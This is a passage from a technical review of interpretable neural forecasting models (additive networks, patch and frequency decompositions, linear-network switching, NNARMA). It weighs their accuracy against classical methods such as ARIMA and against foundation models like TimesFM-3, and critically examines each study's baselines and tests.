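A network's forecast needs no separate explanation if it is a sum of terms that a person can read. The simplest such network has no hidden layers. In Triebe, Laptev and Rajagopal's *AR-Net* (2019), past values feed directly into the output, so the network is an ordinary autoregression whose weights come from gradient descent instead of least squares. On artificial series, it recovered the true coefficients as accurately as least squares did. One test used 1,000 observations and 20 lags, of which only three mattered. With a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, AR-Net's coefficients had a total error of 3.2%, compared with 18.3% for least squares without a penalty. Even so, the two models forecast about equally well. Triebe and colleagues note that hidden layers could make AR-Net more accurate, but it would no longer be directly interpretable.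 Later designers keep the hidden layers but try to confine them to parts of the network where they do less harm to readability.

### Additive networks

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, extend the GAM to sequences. Their generalized additive time series model (GATSM) first passes every input value through that input's shape function $f_m$, which is the same at all time steps. Each shape function is a weighted mix of 100 small networks that all inputs share. An attention module then gives each past step $u$ a weight $a_{t,u}$. With a single set of attention weights, the forecast is

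$$\hat y_t = \sum_{u \le t} a_{t,u} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m f_m(x_{u,m})$$

Suppose an hour of frost has a weighted curve value $w_m f_m$ of 6 gigawatts. If that hour receives an attention weight of 0.5, the frost contributes 3 gigawatts to the forecast. The attention weights depend on all the inputs, so a change in humidity at some other hour could reduce the weight to 0.25 and the contribution to 1.5 gigawatts, even though the frost is the same. The contributions to any one forecast are exact, but no single curve gives the effect of frost. GATSM can also use up to eight sets of attention weights, each with its own $w_m$, and with more than one set, the rest of the history can reverse the sign of a contribution.

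"Additive" is therefore a weaker requirement here than in an ordinary GAM. Kim and colleagues define an additive time-series model as a sum of functions, each of which may depend on one input value and the entire history. Any model fits this definition, since one term could be the whole model and the others zero. GATSM is more readable than an arbitrary model because it is built from fixed curves and varying multipliers.

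Kim and colleagues tested it on eight datasets. Five are for classification, such as detecting abnormal heartbeats. In the other three, the models predict energy use, daily rainfall in Australia and particulate pollution in Beijing from related readings such as temperature, humidity or other pollutants. The inputs don't include past values of the target, so these tasks differ from ordinary forecasting. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains, averaged over five runs. NATM is an earlier additive network with a separate curve for each input at each time step, and GRU is a recurrent network.

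| Model | Time steps used | Energy use | Rainfall | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last only | 0.482 | 0.004 | 0.241 |
| EBM | Last only | −0.200 | 0.004 | 0.324 |
| NATM | All | 0.304 | 0.038 | 0.548 |
| GATSM | All | 0.493 | 0.073 | 0.583 |
| GRU | All | 0.435 | 0.089 | 0.701 |
| Transformer | All | 0.263 | 0.098 | 0.711 |

GATSM was less accurate than the transformer on air quality, although Kim and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of black-box models. GATSM left 41.7% of the variance unexplained and the transformer 28.9%, so the transformer's squared error was about 31% lower and its root mean squared error about 17% lower. The standard deviations across runs were below 0.03, so random variation in training does not explain the difference. GATSM did best on energy use, but that dataset has only 137 series, GATSM's standard deviation was 0.17, and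 a linear model that used only the last time step scored almost the same.

Kim and colleagues gave the linear model and the EBM no history, which put them at a disadvantage. An analyst could have supplied earlier readings as extra columns. NATM, which uses the history, reached 0.548 on air quality, so most of GATSM's advantage over the EBM comes from access to past readings. The attention module may add something more, but GATSM's and NATM's scores are close relative to their variation between runs.

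GATSM's plotted curves at least make faults visible, as the flat temperature curves did in Henan. In an earlier version of *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2024) report that predicted particulate pollution starts to fall once sulphur dioxide or ozone passes a certain level, which contradicts what is known about air pollution. They suspect a shortage of data at high levels or an interaction with other inputs.

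Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, designed their model, HNAM, for retail planners, who tend to start from a normal level of sales and adjust it for known events. The forecast has the same form:

$$\hat y_t = \text{level}_t + \sum_i c_{i,t}\, z_{i,t}$$

A network estimates the level from past sales, the calendar and the attributes of the product and store. The $z_{i,t}$ are covariates such as a promotion (0 or 1) or a change in price, and a separate network estimates the coefficient $c_{i,t}$ of each one for each day. The user ranks the covariates, for example in the order weekday, price, promotion, holiday. A coefficient can depend only on its own covariate and those ranked earlier. With this ranking, the effect of a promotion can depend on the weekday, but the effect of a Saturday is the same with or without a promotion.

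For example, if the level is 100 units, Saturday might add 30 compared with Tuesday, the reference day. A promotion might add 25 on a Tuesday and 40 on a Saturday. The forecast for a promoted Saturday is then 100 + 30 + 40 = 170. The ranking determines how to divide the credit for an interaction, whereas a GAM uses averaging and Shapley values split the credit. The ranking is still a convention, because a model that ranked promotion before weekday could make the same forecasts and explain them differently.

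A planner can see that the promotion adds 40 units, but not why the network produced that number. The multiplication also restricts the model, because a covariate whose value is zero contributes nothing. In one example from the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita, sales stayed high on a day without a promotion that fell between promotion days. HNAM had no promotion effect on that day and did not predict the high sales. The temporal fusion transformer (TFT), a network that combines recurrence with attention, predicted them.

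Feddersen and Cleophas compared the models' forecasts of daily sales up to two weeks ahead, using 701 series from three retailers and five test months. They chose products with high and steady sales. The table gives mean absolute errors, each divided by the standard deviation of its series. ETS is exponential smoothing, which gives most weight to recent sales and uses no covariates. The gaps compare HNAM as the interpretable model with TFT as the deep network.

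| Retailer | HNAM | TFT | ETS | SARIMAX | Prophet | Gap, absolute error | Gap, root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.796 | 0.838 | −5% | −8% |
| Medium-sized retailer | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.647 | 0.715 | 0.674 | 0% | 7% |
| Favorita | 0.430 | 0.413 | 0.591 | 0.637 | 0.643 | 4% | 16% |

HNAM's absolute error is close to TFT's. Its squared error compares less favorably at two of the three retailers, so it made more large errors there. Feddersen and Cleophas observe that it often forecasts poorly after the level of sales changes suddenly.

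HNAM's error was 28% to 40% lower than that of SARIMAX, the classical linear model with covariates, but this comparison is less informative than it looks. SARIMAX did worse than ETS at every retailer even though ETS had no covariates, which suggests that the automatic procedure fitted SARIMAX poorly. The networks also learned from all of a retailer's series at once, while SARIMAX was fitted to each series separately.

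### Splitting the forecast by stretch of history

Some networks show which parts of the data a forecast comes from. *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) divides the past values of every variable, and the known future values of the covariates, into patches, which cover 24 hours each for electricity prices. The model encodes each patch separately, combines the patches in a single attention step, and turns the result into a forecast using only linear operations. The forecast is therefore an exact sum of one contribution per patch. In one forecast for the Belgian market, the largest contributions came from the previous day's prices and from the expected load and generation for the day being forecast.

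A trader learns from this how much yesterday's prices contributed to the forecast for 6 p.m., but not what the forecast would have been if yesterday's prices had been 10 euros higher. Each patch passes through nonlinear layers before the attention step, so its contribution may not change in proportion to its values. Because attention weights sum to one, a change in one patch also alters the contributions of the others. With LEAR, the trader could work out the effect of that increase from the coefficients, at least on the transformed price scale.

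Tomioka and Yoshimura checked PatchDecomp's attributions with a deletion test on five electricity markets. In all five, removing the highest-ranked patches changed the forecast more than removing random ones did. The changes were also larger than those from deleting TFT's top-ranked inputs, but this is weaker evidence because one network may be more sensitive than another to any deletion. When they retrained PatchDecomp from different random starting points, it highlighted roughly the same patches each time, while TFT's attributions varied considerably in some markets.

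PatchDecomp had the lowest mean absolute error in two of the five markets, one of them by only 0.01, and TFT had the lowest in the other three. The accuracy gap between PatchDecomp and the best other network ranged from −5% in the American PJM market to 8% in Germany. Results were more uneven on seven standard benchmarks without covariates. PatchDecomp did well on hourly transformer temperatures, but DLinear's squared error was about 40% lower on one set of 15-minute readings. DLinear is the simpler model, and its weights are also readable because it is a linear map from past to future values.

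### Splitting the forecast by cycle

Daily and weekly cycles are easier for many users to think about than patches. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FreqLens*, compare the series with 32 cosine waves, whose frequencies can change during training. The model selects eight waves, passes the coefficient of each through its own small network and adds the results to obtain $\hat y_{\text{freq}}$. Another network receives the whole history and produces a second forecast, $\hat y_{\text{res}}$. The final forecast is a weighted average:

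$$\hat y = \alpha\,\hat y_{\text{freq}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_{\text{res}}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that each wave's contribution is its Shapley value. This follows because each term in a sum adds the same amount whatever the order. But the proof covers only $\hat y_{\text{freq}}$, and the model also depends on the second network, which is an ordinary black box. On road-traffic data, a version without that network had a squared error of 3.14, compared with 0.27 for the full model. Chen and colleagues standardise their data, so always forecasting the average would give an error of roughly 1.

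The deletion test is more troubling, because removing the eight highest-ranked waves, the same number the model selects, changed the weather forecasts by only about 0.000003 on the standardised scale. Chen and colleagues correctly reply that the mathematical guarantee does not depend on this test, but a guarantee of exactness is of little use if the terms it describes hardly affect the forecast.

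The paper also presents the learned frequencies as discoveries, but its traffic and weather results don't show that the model learned a cycle from the data. On the traffic data, all five training runs ended with cycles of about 24.6 and 11.8 hours, close to a day and half a day. However, training starts from 32 frequencies spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between periods of 2 and 96 hours, and these already include periods of 24.3 and 11.5 hours. Fixing the frequencies in advance even gave a slightly lower squared error than learning them, 0.264 instead of 0.268. On the weather data, all five runs found a "weekly" cycle of exactly 160 hours, the longest period the model allows (ten times its input window of 96 ten-minute steps).

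FreqLens had the lowest squared error on five of seven benchmarks, but on electricity consumption its squared error was almost five times that of iTransformer, which applies attention across series. Its lead in squared error did not always hold for absolute error. On weather, its squared error was less than half that of PatchTST, while their absolute errors were almost identical. On traffic, its squared error was 39% lower than iTransformer's, but its absolute error was 20% higher. A model that avoids large misses can produce this pattern, but differences of this size need replication before anyone relies on them.

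### Choosing between a linear model and a network

Hybrid models combine an interpretable model with a network that captures what the first model misses. A long-established version fits an ARIMA model and then trains a network on its errors, and electricity price forecasters also combine linear models with networks. Every forecast from such a hybrid is partly opaque. In *AALF* ("almost always linear forecasting"), Jakobs and Liebig (2024) instead switch between the two models, so each forecast comes entirely from one of them.

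The method needs a period of data that neither model has used for training. At each step $t$ of this period, it compares the squared errors of the linear autoregression $f$ and the network $g$:

$$\ell(t) = \big(f(\mathbf{x}_t)-y_t\big)^2 - \big(g(\mathbf{x}_t)-y_t\big)^2$$

The user sets $p$, the minimum share of steps at which the method uses the linear model. If the values of $\ell$ at five steps are −3, −1, 0.5, 2 and 9, the linear model is better at the first two. With $p = 0.8$, the linear model must make at least four of the five forecasts, so the best choice is to use the network only at the last step, where it helps most. The total squared error is then 2.5 higher than it would be without this minimum. A classifier learns to predict these choices from information available beforehand, including recent values, the difference between the two forecasts and the models' latest errors.

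Jakobs and Liebig used six collections with more than 3,500 series and forecast one step ahead. The root mean squared errors below are averages over the series in each collection, and the network is the one they selected for that collection.

| Collection | Series | Linear autoregression | Network | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | 5 | 0.086 | 0.063 | 27% |
| NN5 (banking) | 111 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 7% |
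| Weather | 2,997 | 0.673 | 0.665 | 1% |
| Pedestrian counts | 66 | 0.287 | 0.232 | 19% |
| KDD Cup (environmental) | 255 | 0.362 | 0.367 | −1% |
| Solar power | 137 | 0.220 | 0.193 | 12% |

These gaps probably overstate how much interpretability reduces accuracy. Jakobs and Liebig selected the networks partly by their test errors, which slightly favours the networks, and the linear model was very basic. For hourly data, it used only the last 24 values and no covariates, so it had no access to the day of the week or to values from a week earlier. The networks had the same short window but could learn nonlinear patterns from all the series together.

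A selector that always made the best choice could match the network's overall error while rarely using the network for more than 10% to 15% of forecasts. This is partly due to hindsight. Picking the better forecast at each step after seeing the outcome would beat both models even if they were equally accurate on average. No real selector can therefore be expected to match the network's error while using it so little.

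The trained selector lost more accuracy by staying linear. When AALF had to choose the linear model more than 80% of the time, it did worse than the competing selection methods. At 60% or 70% it matched two of them, and at 50% it beat those two but lost to a third, which used the network considerably more often. AALF usually chose the linear model more often than required, which somewhat reduced its accuracy. The ranking mainly reflects the weather collection, because it supplies 84% of the series and the two base models hardly differ on it.

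For most forecasts, then, the user receives a readable equation. The classifier that determines when to use the network instead is not readable, because it is a collection of random forests, each made of many decision trees. It switches to the network at the steps where it predicts the linear model will do worst, and those may well be the unusual hours for which an operator most wants an explanation.

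### A network inside a regression with ARMA errors

Jensen and Koopman (2026), in *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, replace one part of a familiar equation. The town's demand model had a linear effect of cold, $50 + 2x_t$, and carried 60% of the unexplained demand over to the next day. Their model, NNARMA, would replace the line with a network $f$ and keep the rest:

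$$\hat y_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}) + 0.6\,\big(y_t - f(x_t)\big)$$

To estimate the model, the software picks a set of ARMA coefficients, uses them to filter the correlation out of the errors, and trains the network on the filtered problem. It repeats this with different coefficients until it finds the ones with the lowest squared error. Readers can tell from the ARMA coefficients how long a shock persists, but they cannot interpret the network. With only a few covariates, they could plot the network's output against one or two of them at a time, which Jensen and Koopman leave to further research.

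They predicted daily cloud cover at 861 locations around the Mediterranean from temperature, pressure and two measures of humidity. The test period was 2016 to 2018, and the models received each day's actual weather readings, not forecasts. The main comparison model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps.

The LSTM was significantly less accurate than NNARMA across most of the region when its inputs did not include the previous day's cloud cover. With that input, the two models' accuracy did not differ significantly over most of mainland Europe, but NNARMA remained more accurate over much of the Mediterranean Sea, North Africa and the eastern North Atlantic. Jensen and Koopman gave the LSTM the same layer sizes as NNARMA, and a separately tuned LSTM might have done better. Adding more past values to the LSTM's inputs,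 however, hardly changed these results.

The study also included a linear regression with ARMA errors, which helps isolate what the network itself contributes. NNARMA often beat this model significantly in the mountains, where rising air can abruptly cross the threshold for cloud formation. Over the sea, where conditions change more smoothly, the linear model did comparatively well. Part of NNARMA's advantage over simpler models therefore comes from the ARMA errors, which are as easy to interpret here as in any ARIMAX model.

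### What "comparable accuracy" rests on

A new model can look comparable to black boxes because it is accurate or because its competitors had a poor chance.

| Model | Settings of the competing models | Classical or additive competitors | Check for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATSM | 100 tuning trials each | Linear model and GAMs without history; NATM with it | Standard deviations over five runs |
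| HNAM | TFT mostly at default settings | SARIMAX, Prophet, ETS | None |
| PatchDecomp | Tuned | DLinear on the benchmarks, none for prices | Tests on ranks |
| FreqLens | Defaults | DLinear | t-tests over five runs |
| AALF | No tuning reported | Autoregression without covariates | Tests on ranks |
| NNARMA | LSTM with the same layer sizes | Linear regression with and without ARMA errors | Diebold–Mariano tests |

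None of these studies included a spline GAM with lagged inputs, and only the HNAM and NNARMA studies included a form of ARIMAX. The omission is most surprising in the PatchDecomp study, which took its price data from the benchmark that Lago and colleagues built to compare LEAR with deep networks.

The checks for chance also measure different things. Five training runs with different random starting points show how much randomness in training affects the results, but all five forecast the same test period, so if that period happens to suit a model, every run benefits. Chen and colleagues obtain p-values below 0.001 in this way, but these are weak evidence of how FreqLens would perform the following year. The Diebold–Mariano tests account for variation over time directly, although with 861 locations, about 43 would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if the models were equally accurate everywhere.

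None of these studies tested whether users understood the output. Tomioka and Yoshimura measured how much deletions change a forecast, which is a property of the model. Feddersen and Cleophas wrote in 2024 that no study had clearly compared analysts using a black box with analysts using a forecast made up of separate effects.

The evidence cited for such forecasts is indirect. In one case study, managers made better adjustments when their software listed the covariates behind a forecast. In an older experiment, students forecast 68 monthly series with a program that led them to estimate the trend and then the seasonal pattern, and they did significantly better than those who forecast without this structure. Both results suggest that breaking a forecast into parts helps people. But the students estimated the parts themselves, whereas a planner who reads that a promotion adds 40 units has to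 rely on a network's estimate.

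## How series length, noise and nonlinearity change the accuracy gap

Two models can change places when a series becomes longer or less noisy. Suppose the next value $y$ is $f(x)$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, where $x$ is everything the forecaster knows beforehand. If the forecaster fitted the same kind of model to many fresh samples of the same length, its average squared error would be

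$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}}$$

No model can remove the noise. Bias is the error left after averaging models fitted to different samples, and variance measures how much those models differ. Squared bias roughly corresponds to approximation error, and variance to estimation error. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, which is roughly true in regression.

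| Model | Data | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Short series | 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 3.19 |
| Flexible | Short series | 9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 3.26 |
| Simple | Ten times longer | 9 | 1 | 0.02 | 10.02 | 3.17 |
| Flexible | Ten times longer | 9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 9.25 | 3.04 |

The simple model is more accurate on the short series, and the flexible model is more accurate on the long series. They are equally accurate when the series is 1.44 times its original length. The accuracy gap only changes from −2% to 4% because noise makes up most of the error in every row. Without the noise term, the flexible model's error on the long series would be half the simple model's.

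Noise also increases variance. In a linear regression with $p$ coefficients and $n$ observations, the variance term is about $\sigma^2 p/n$, so if the noise variance doubles, the flexible model needs twice as much data to match the simpler one.

The effect of nonlinearity on the bias depends on the range of the inputs. For the earlier demand curve, $50 + 0.1\,(T-15)^2$ gigawatts, even the best straight line over 5 to 25 °C is wrong by up to 5 gigawatts. Over 0 to 10 °C, a straight line can stay within 1.25 gigawatts of the curve, although demand varies by 20 gigawatts. A network may therefore have little room to improve on a linear model even when the relationship is nonlinear. A GAM could fit this curve over either range.

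This reasoning applies to models that learn from the series they forecast. A zero-shot foundation model's weights are fixed before it receives the series, so it can have low variance on a series of 24 values. More data may then help a simpler model more than it helps the foundation model.

### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

Because $f$ and $\sigma^2$ are unknown in real data, Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated series from nine known processes. This also ensured that TimesFM-3 could not have seen the test series during pretraining. They generated 200 series for each combination of process and length (24, 48, 96 or 200 observations), 7,200 in all, and had every model forecast the next 12 steps. They fixed the processes, tests and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before the first forecasts, although the first public timestamp is from the next day.

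The classical methods were automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, seasonal naive, the Theta method (a simple way of extrapolating trends) and an average of three of these. All received the true season length, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values. The results below compare TimesFM-3 with the classical methods by mean MASE.

| Process | Result |
|---|---|
| Autoregression with one lag | TimesFM-3 at least as accurate as automatic ARIMA |
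| Autoregression with a moving-average term | The same, except at 200 observations |
| Trending ARIMA | Close, with small classical leads in some cases |
| Seasonal ARIMA | Automatic ARIMA clearly ahead from 48 observations |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | Automatic ARIMA ahead by 4–12% from 48 observations |
| Sudden change of level | TimesFM-3 slightly ahead |
| Logistic growth towards a ceiling | Depends on length |
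| Intermittent demand (mostly zeros) | Depends on the error measure |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | About level |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations, automatic ARIMA in 10 and the other classical methods in the remaining 10. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than automatic ARIMA in 11 combinations and significantly less accurate in 9. The test usually could not detect differences below about 6%, so the two models may still differ in accuracy in the other 16 combinations.

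None of the five hypotheses fully held. At 24 observations, TimesFM-3 beat the classical model of the correct type, although one hypothesis was that the classical model would win, most clearly on the shortest series.

### When the right model cannot be estimated

The reversal is clearest in the seasonal ARIMA data. With only two yearly cycles, TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than automatic ARIMA's (1.32 against 2.28). With at least four cycles (48 observations or more), ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's, an accuracy gap of about −27% to −31% as a percentage of ARIMA's error.

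ARIMA was the correct type of model in both cases, but with two cycles of data the automatic procedure did not choose a seasonal model for any series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory call this a problem of *estimability*, meaning whether the available data are enough to fit the correct model. Automatic exponential smoothing failed in the same way on data from an exponential-smoothing process. Its error was 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3.

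AICc helps explain the exponential-smoothing failure. A monthly seasonal model with a trend has about 17 parameters, most of them for the starting seasonal pattern, while the simplest non-seasonal model has three. With 24 observations, AICc selects the seasonal model over the simplest one only if it cuts the typical one-step error by a factor of about 15, but with 48, a factor of about 1.6 is enough.

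This is a failure of automatic selection and is weak evidence about readable models in general. On the seasonal ARIMA data with two cycles, seasonal naive, which has no coefficients to estimate, had an error of about 1.03, compared with 1.32 for TimesFM-3. Using the best readable method as the baseline changes the gap from 42% to about −28%. An analyst who knew that the data were monthly and looked at a plot would probably have considered seasonal naive.

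Ebrahim and El-Kotory separated the error due to choosing a model from the error due to fitting it by adding an "oracle" ARIMA, which is given the true number of terms and estimates only the coefficients. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations with ARIMA data. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes at 24 observations, having to choose the terms raised automatic ARIMA's error by 10–14%. Forecasters don't know the true number of terms in practice, but someone who understands the process may be able to rule out many unsuitable models. The oracle result for seasonal data with two cycles is unreliable because most of the fits did not converge.

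In a second version of the simulation, each series had its own randomly drawn parameters. Each doubling of series length shifted the ratio of the two models' errors in automatic ARIMA's favour by about 18% on seasonal ARIMA data and 10% on exponential-smoothing data. The ratio shifted in TimesFM-3's favour on intermittent demand and on series with a change of level. The decomposition predicts this pattern if a pretrained network's variance is already small. More data make the ARIMA coefficients more precise, which helps most when an ARIMA equation can describe the process.

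### Nonlinear and noisy processes

TimesFM-3 was not always the most accurate method where linear models were misspecified. On logistic growth with 96 observations, automatic ARIMA's error was 1.62 times that of the best method, but another classical method beat TimesFM-3 by a wide margin.

On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22–27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. Demand averaged 1.5 units but was zero in about 70% of periods, so the median was zero. Forecasting zero therefore minimised the expected absolute error, on which MASE is based. Always forecasting zero had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every series length, though a shop couldn't use that forecast to plan its stock. Squared error favours forecasts near the mean, and on that measure TimesFM-3's usual forecast, the median, was less accurate than simple methods. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory averaged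 the model's nine quantiles instead, its squared error was about the same as the historical average's.

Outliers favoured the network. In one version, each past value had a 3% chance of being shifted far from its true level, while the values to be forecast stayed clean. On seasonal ARIMA data, these outliers moved the error ratio about 14% towards TimesFM-3. Automatic ARIMA was still more accurate at two of the three longer lengths, but by 15% and 5%. A few bad readings can distort the choice of an ARIMA model and its coefficients. Checking the data before fitting the model could reduce this damage.

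### The worst case and longer horizons

TimesFM-3's main advantage in the simulation was that its error was never far above that of the best method. Ebrahim and El-Kotory divided each method's error by the best method's error for each combination of process and length. The highest ratio was 1.31 for TimesFM-3 and 2.22 for automatic ARIMA. For a company with thousands of different series and no time to inspect them, a low worst-case ratio may matter more than a low average error.

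However, the size of this advantage depends on the comparison. Without the two-cycle cases, automatic ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62. In the version with random parameters, the worst ratios were 1.56 for TimesFM-3 and 2.12 for the best classical method. They became almost equal, 1.55 and 1.58, when the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being told about it. This happened because seasonal naive was no longer given the seasonal period, so ARIMA was compared with a less accurate forecast, and not because ARIMA improved in its worst case.

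Other foundation models were less consistent than TimesFM-3. The worst ratio was 2.18 for its predecessor TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex and 2.75 for Chronos-2, all close to automatic ARIMA's or worse.

TimesFM-3 also lost this advantage at longer horizons. Ebrahim and El-Kotory regenerated the series and forecast 48 steps ahead. The worst ratios below exclude logistic growth.

| Forecast steps | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA |
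|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

Logistic growth produced the most serious failure. With 200 observations, the series had levelled off near 200 when the forecast began, but TimesFM-3 predicted a decline to 128 by step 48, and Chronos-2 a decline to 146. Over the whole horizon, TimesFM-3's MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive. A user could trace a wrong trend in an ARIMA forecast to its differencing and its constant, but has no similar way to explain TimesFM-3's decline.

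### From simulated to real series

The simulation barely tests covariates. In one check, TimesFM-3 received the time of year as a sine and a cosine on the two seasonal processes, and its error rose in seven of eight cases. The simulation included no outside influence such as temperature or price, and it did not test a GAM. The results therefore apply to ARIMA, not ARIMAX, and do not show how well either model uses a weather forecast.

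Real series also mix structures that the simulation keeps apart. Ebrahim and El-Kotory predicted the relative accuracy of TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA on real monthly series from the models' results on the most similar simulated series. The correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.06, so an analyst cannot choose a model for an individual series by finding the simulated series most like it.

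The effect of length carried over on average. Ebrahim and El-Kotory took 1,000 monthly series from M4, a large forecasting competition, and gave each model only the most recent part of the history. The table shows mean MASE. The combination averages the forecasts from Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

| History used | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Combination | Gap, TimesFM-3 to ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
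| Last 24 months | 1.046 | 1.175 | 1.096 | 11% |
| Last 48 months | 0.961 | 1.019 | 0.955 | 6% |
| Last 96 months | 0.942 | 0.979 | 0.947 | 4% |
| Full (median 281 months) | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.929 | 1% |

The network's lead over ARIMA almost disappears as the history grows. The combination catches up with only four years of history, and its forecast is still an average of three models with known equations. M4 has been public for years, so contamination could have helped TimesFM-3, but that would not easily explain why the gap shrinks with longer histories.

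### A network trained on covariate-driven data

*A Comparative Time Series Analysis of the ARIMA and Temporal Fusion Transformer* (Ticzon, Abromowitz and Sadler, 2025) uses simulated data to compare ARIMA with the temporal fusion transformer (TFT), the network tested against HNAM on retail sales. The researchers generated 50 series of 52,704 observations each, with the target a linear combination of covariates. They then changed one condition at a time, testing less noise, more noise, less training data, and a nonlinear combination of the covariates.

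ARIMA had lower average errors than the TFT at every horizon and under every condition. This is plausible for the linear data, because a linear model has no bias there and the network can at best match it. The decomposition also favours the simpler model when there is less training data or more noise.

The nonlinear result is harder to explain. With tens of thousands of observations, a well-trained network should have little variance, and it can represent curves that a linear model cannot. If it is still less accurate, either the curvature was too weak to matter over the range of the covariates, or the network did not learn it, possibly because of poor tuning. A TFT has many settings, including its size, learning rate and length of history, and bad choices can increase error more than a moderate bias does in a linear model.

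Fitting the TFT to the linear data without noise would help check its tuning. A properly tuned network should forecast that data almost perfectly, so a large error would suggest a problem with its training. Until poor tuning is ruled out, Ticzon and colleagues' result is good evidence that ARIMA is hard to beat on linear data, but weak evidence that it beats networks on nonlinear data.

### Nineteen years of enrolments

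Real series can be far shorter than those in either simulation. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026) forecasts how many new students would start at a public university the following year, using series of 19 annual values each for domestic and international students. Each forecast used only data up to the year in which it was made.

For domestic students, the study also tested a covariate that scores the pressure on the university from 0 to 100. Language models assigned the scores based on documents about each year. The table gives mean absolute error as a number of students. Persistence repeats last year's number. Chronos-Bolt-Tiny is a small foundation model with about 9 million parameters.

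| Model | Without covariate | With covariate |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 371.5 | 371.5 |
| ARIMA | 508.8 | 698.1 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Tiny | 358.1 | 321.3 |

Adding the covariate raised ARIMA's error by 37%. With the covariate, the gap to Chronos-Bolt-Tiny is 54% for ARIMA but 14% for persistence. Without it, the network's lead over persistence is only 4%. A study that used ARIMAX as its only interpretable model would have made interpretability appear to reduce accuracy greatly.

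Ordinary estimation error in one more coefficient is unlikely to explain the 63% rise in ARIMA's mean squared error, because with 15 observations it adds about 1/15 of the noise variance, or 7%. Extrapolation may be the cause. The pressure index stayed between 6 and 58 until 2019, then jumped to 86 in 2020 and 95 in 2021, so a linear model fitted to the earlier years would have had to extrapolate far beyond its data. A forecaster who could see the coefficient could have limited its effect or left the covariate out.

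The network's improvement is also uncertain. Chronos-Bolt-Tiny was the best of ten foundation models on a handful of annual forecasts, so part of its lead may be luck. Its gain from the covariate may be overstated too. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues told the language models to score each year using only evidence available at the time, but this instruction cannot remove what the models learned about later years in training.

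The international results are similar. When Jetwiriyanon and colleagues added Google Trends search data, ARIMA's error was 364 students, compared with about 210 for persistence. Moirai-Small, the best network without covariates, had an error of 169, and adding search data increased that error. With so few observations, covariates can make networks less accurate too.

### Ten years of a stock index

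A long series can still contain little that helps a model forecast. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Multivariate Temporal Convolutional Networks with Global Market Indicators*, Marakub and Zarlis (2026) used 2,591 daily values of the LQ45, an index of 45 Indonesian stocks, to forecast the next day's value. They used a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides small learned filters along the past values. The covariates were the oil price, an American interest rate and the VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility.

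| Model | Root mean squared error | Search and training time |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 7.47 | 6 seconds |
| TCN, past index values only | 10.57 | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| TCN with covariates | 13.02 | 1 hour 32 minutes |

The accuracy gap between ARIMAX and the better network is −42%, and all the differences were significant in Diebold–Mariano tests. Marakub and Zarlis tuned each network over 150 trials, but every design they tried used seven days of history and the same two-step pattern of filters, so a different network might have done better.

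Adding covariates made the network less accurate. Removing the oil price lowered its error from 13.02 to 10.88, close to the error of the network without covariates. Removing the VIX lowered it to 11.77. Removing the past values of the index raised it to 53.78, which shows that nearly all the usable information is in those past values.

Tomorrow's index is usually close to today's, so the obvious baseline is a forecast that repeats today's value. Marakub and Zarlis did not report this baseline. ARIMAX can reproduce it almost exactly with a coefficient near one on the latest value, while the TCN has to approximate it through several nonlinear layers. The −42% gap may mostly reflect how poorly the TCN learned to copy its last input, and it does not establish that ARIMAX detected a market pattern a trader could use.

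### Sorting series by their structure

Single series leave open whether a result depends on the subject, such as stocks or students, or on the shape of the data. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, sort series by three properties instead of by subject:

- *Trend strength* compares the variation in the trend with the irregular remainder.
- *Seasonality strength* does the same for the daily cycle.
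- *Forecastability* is one minus the normalised spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a series spreads its variation over different frequencies.

If a series spreads its variation equally over 4 of 256 possible frequencies, its normalised entropy is $\log 4/\log 256 = 0.25$ and its forecastability is 0.75. White noise spreads its variation equally over all frequencies, so its forecastability is zero. Splitting each of the three properties into high and low at 0.4 gives eight groups. Xue and colleagues drew about 160 series per group (1,290 in total) from the computer traffic of the payment platform Alipay, so that no common type of series dominates the average.

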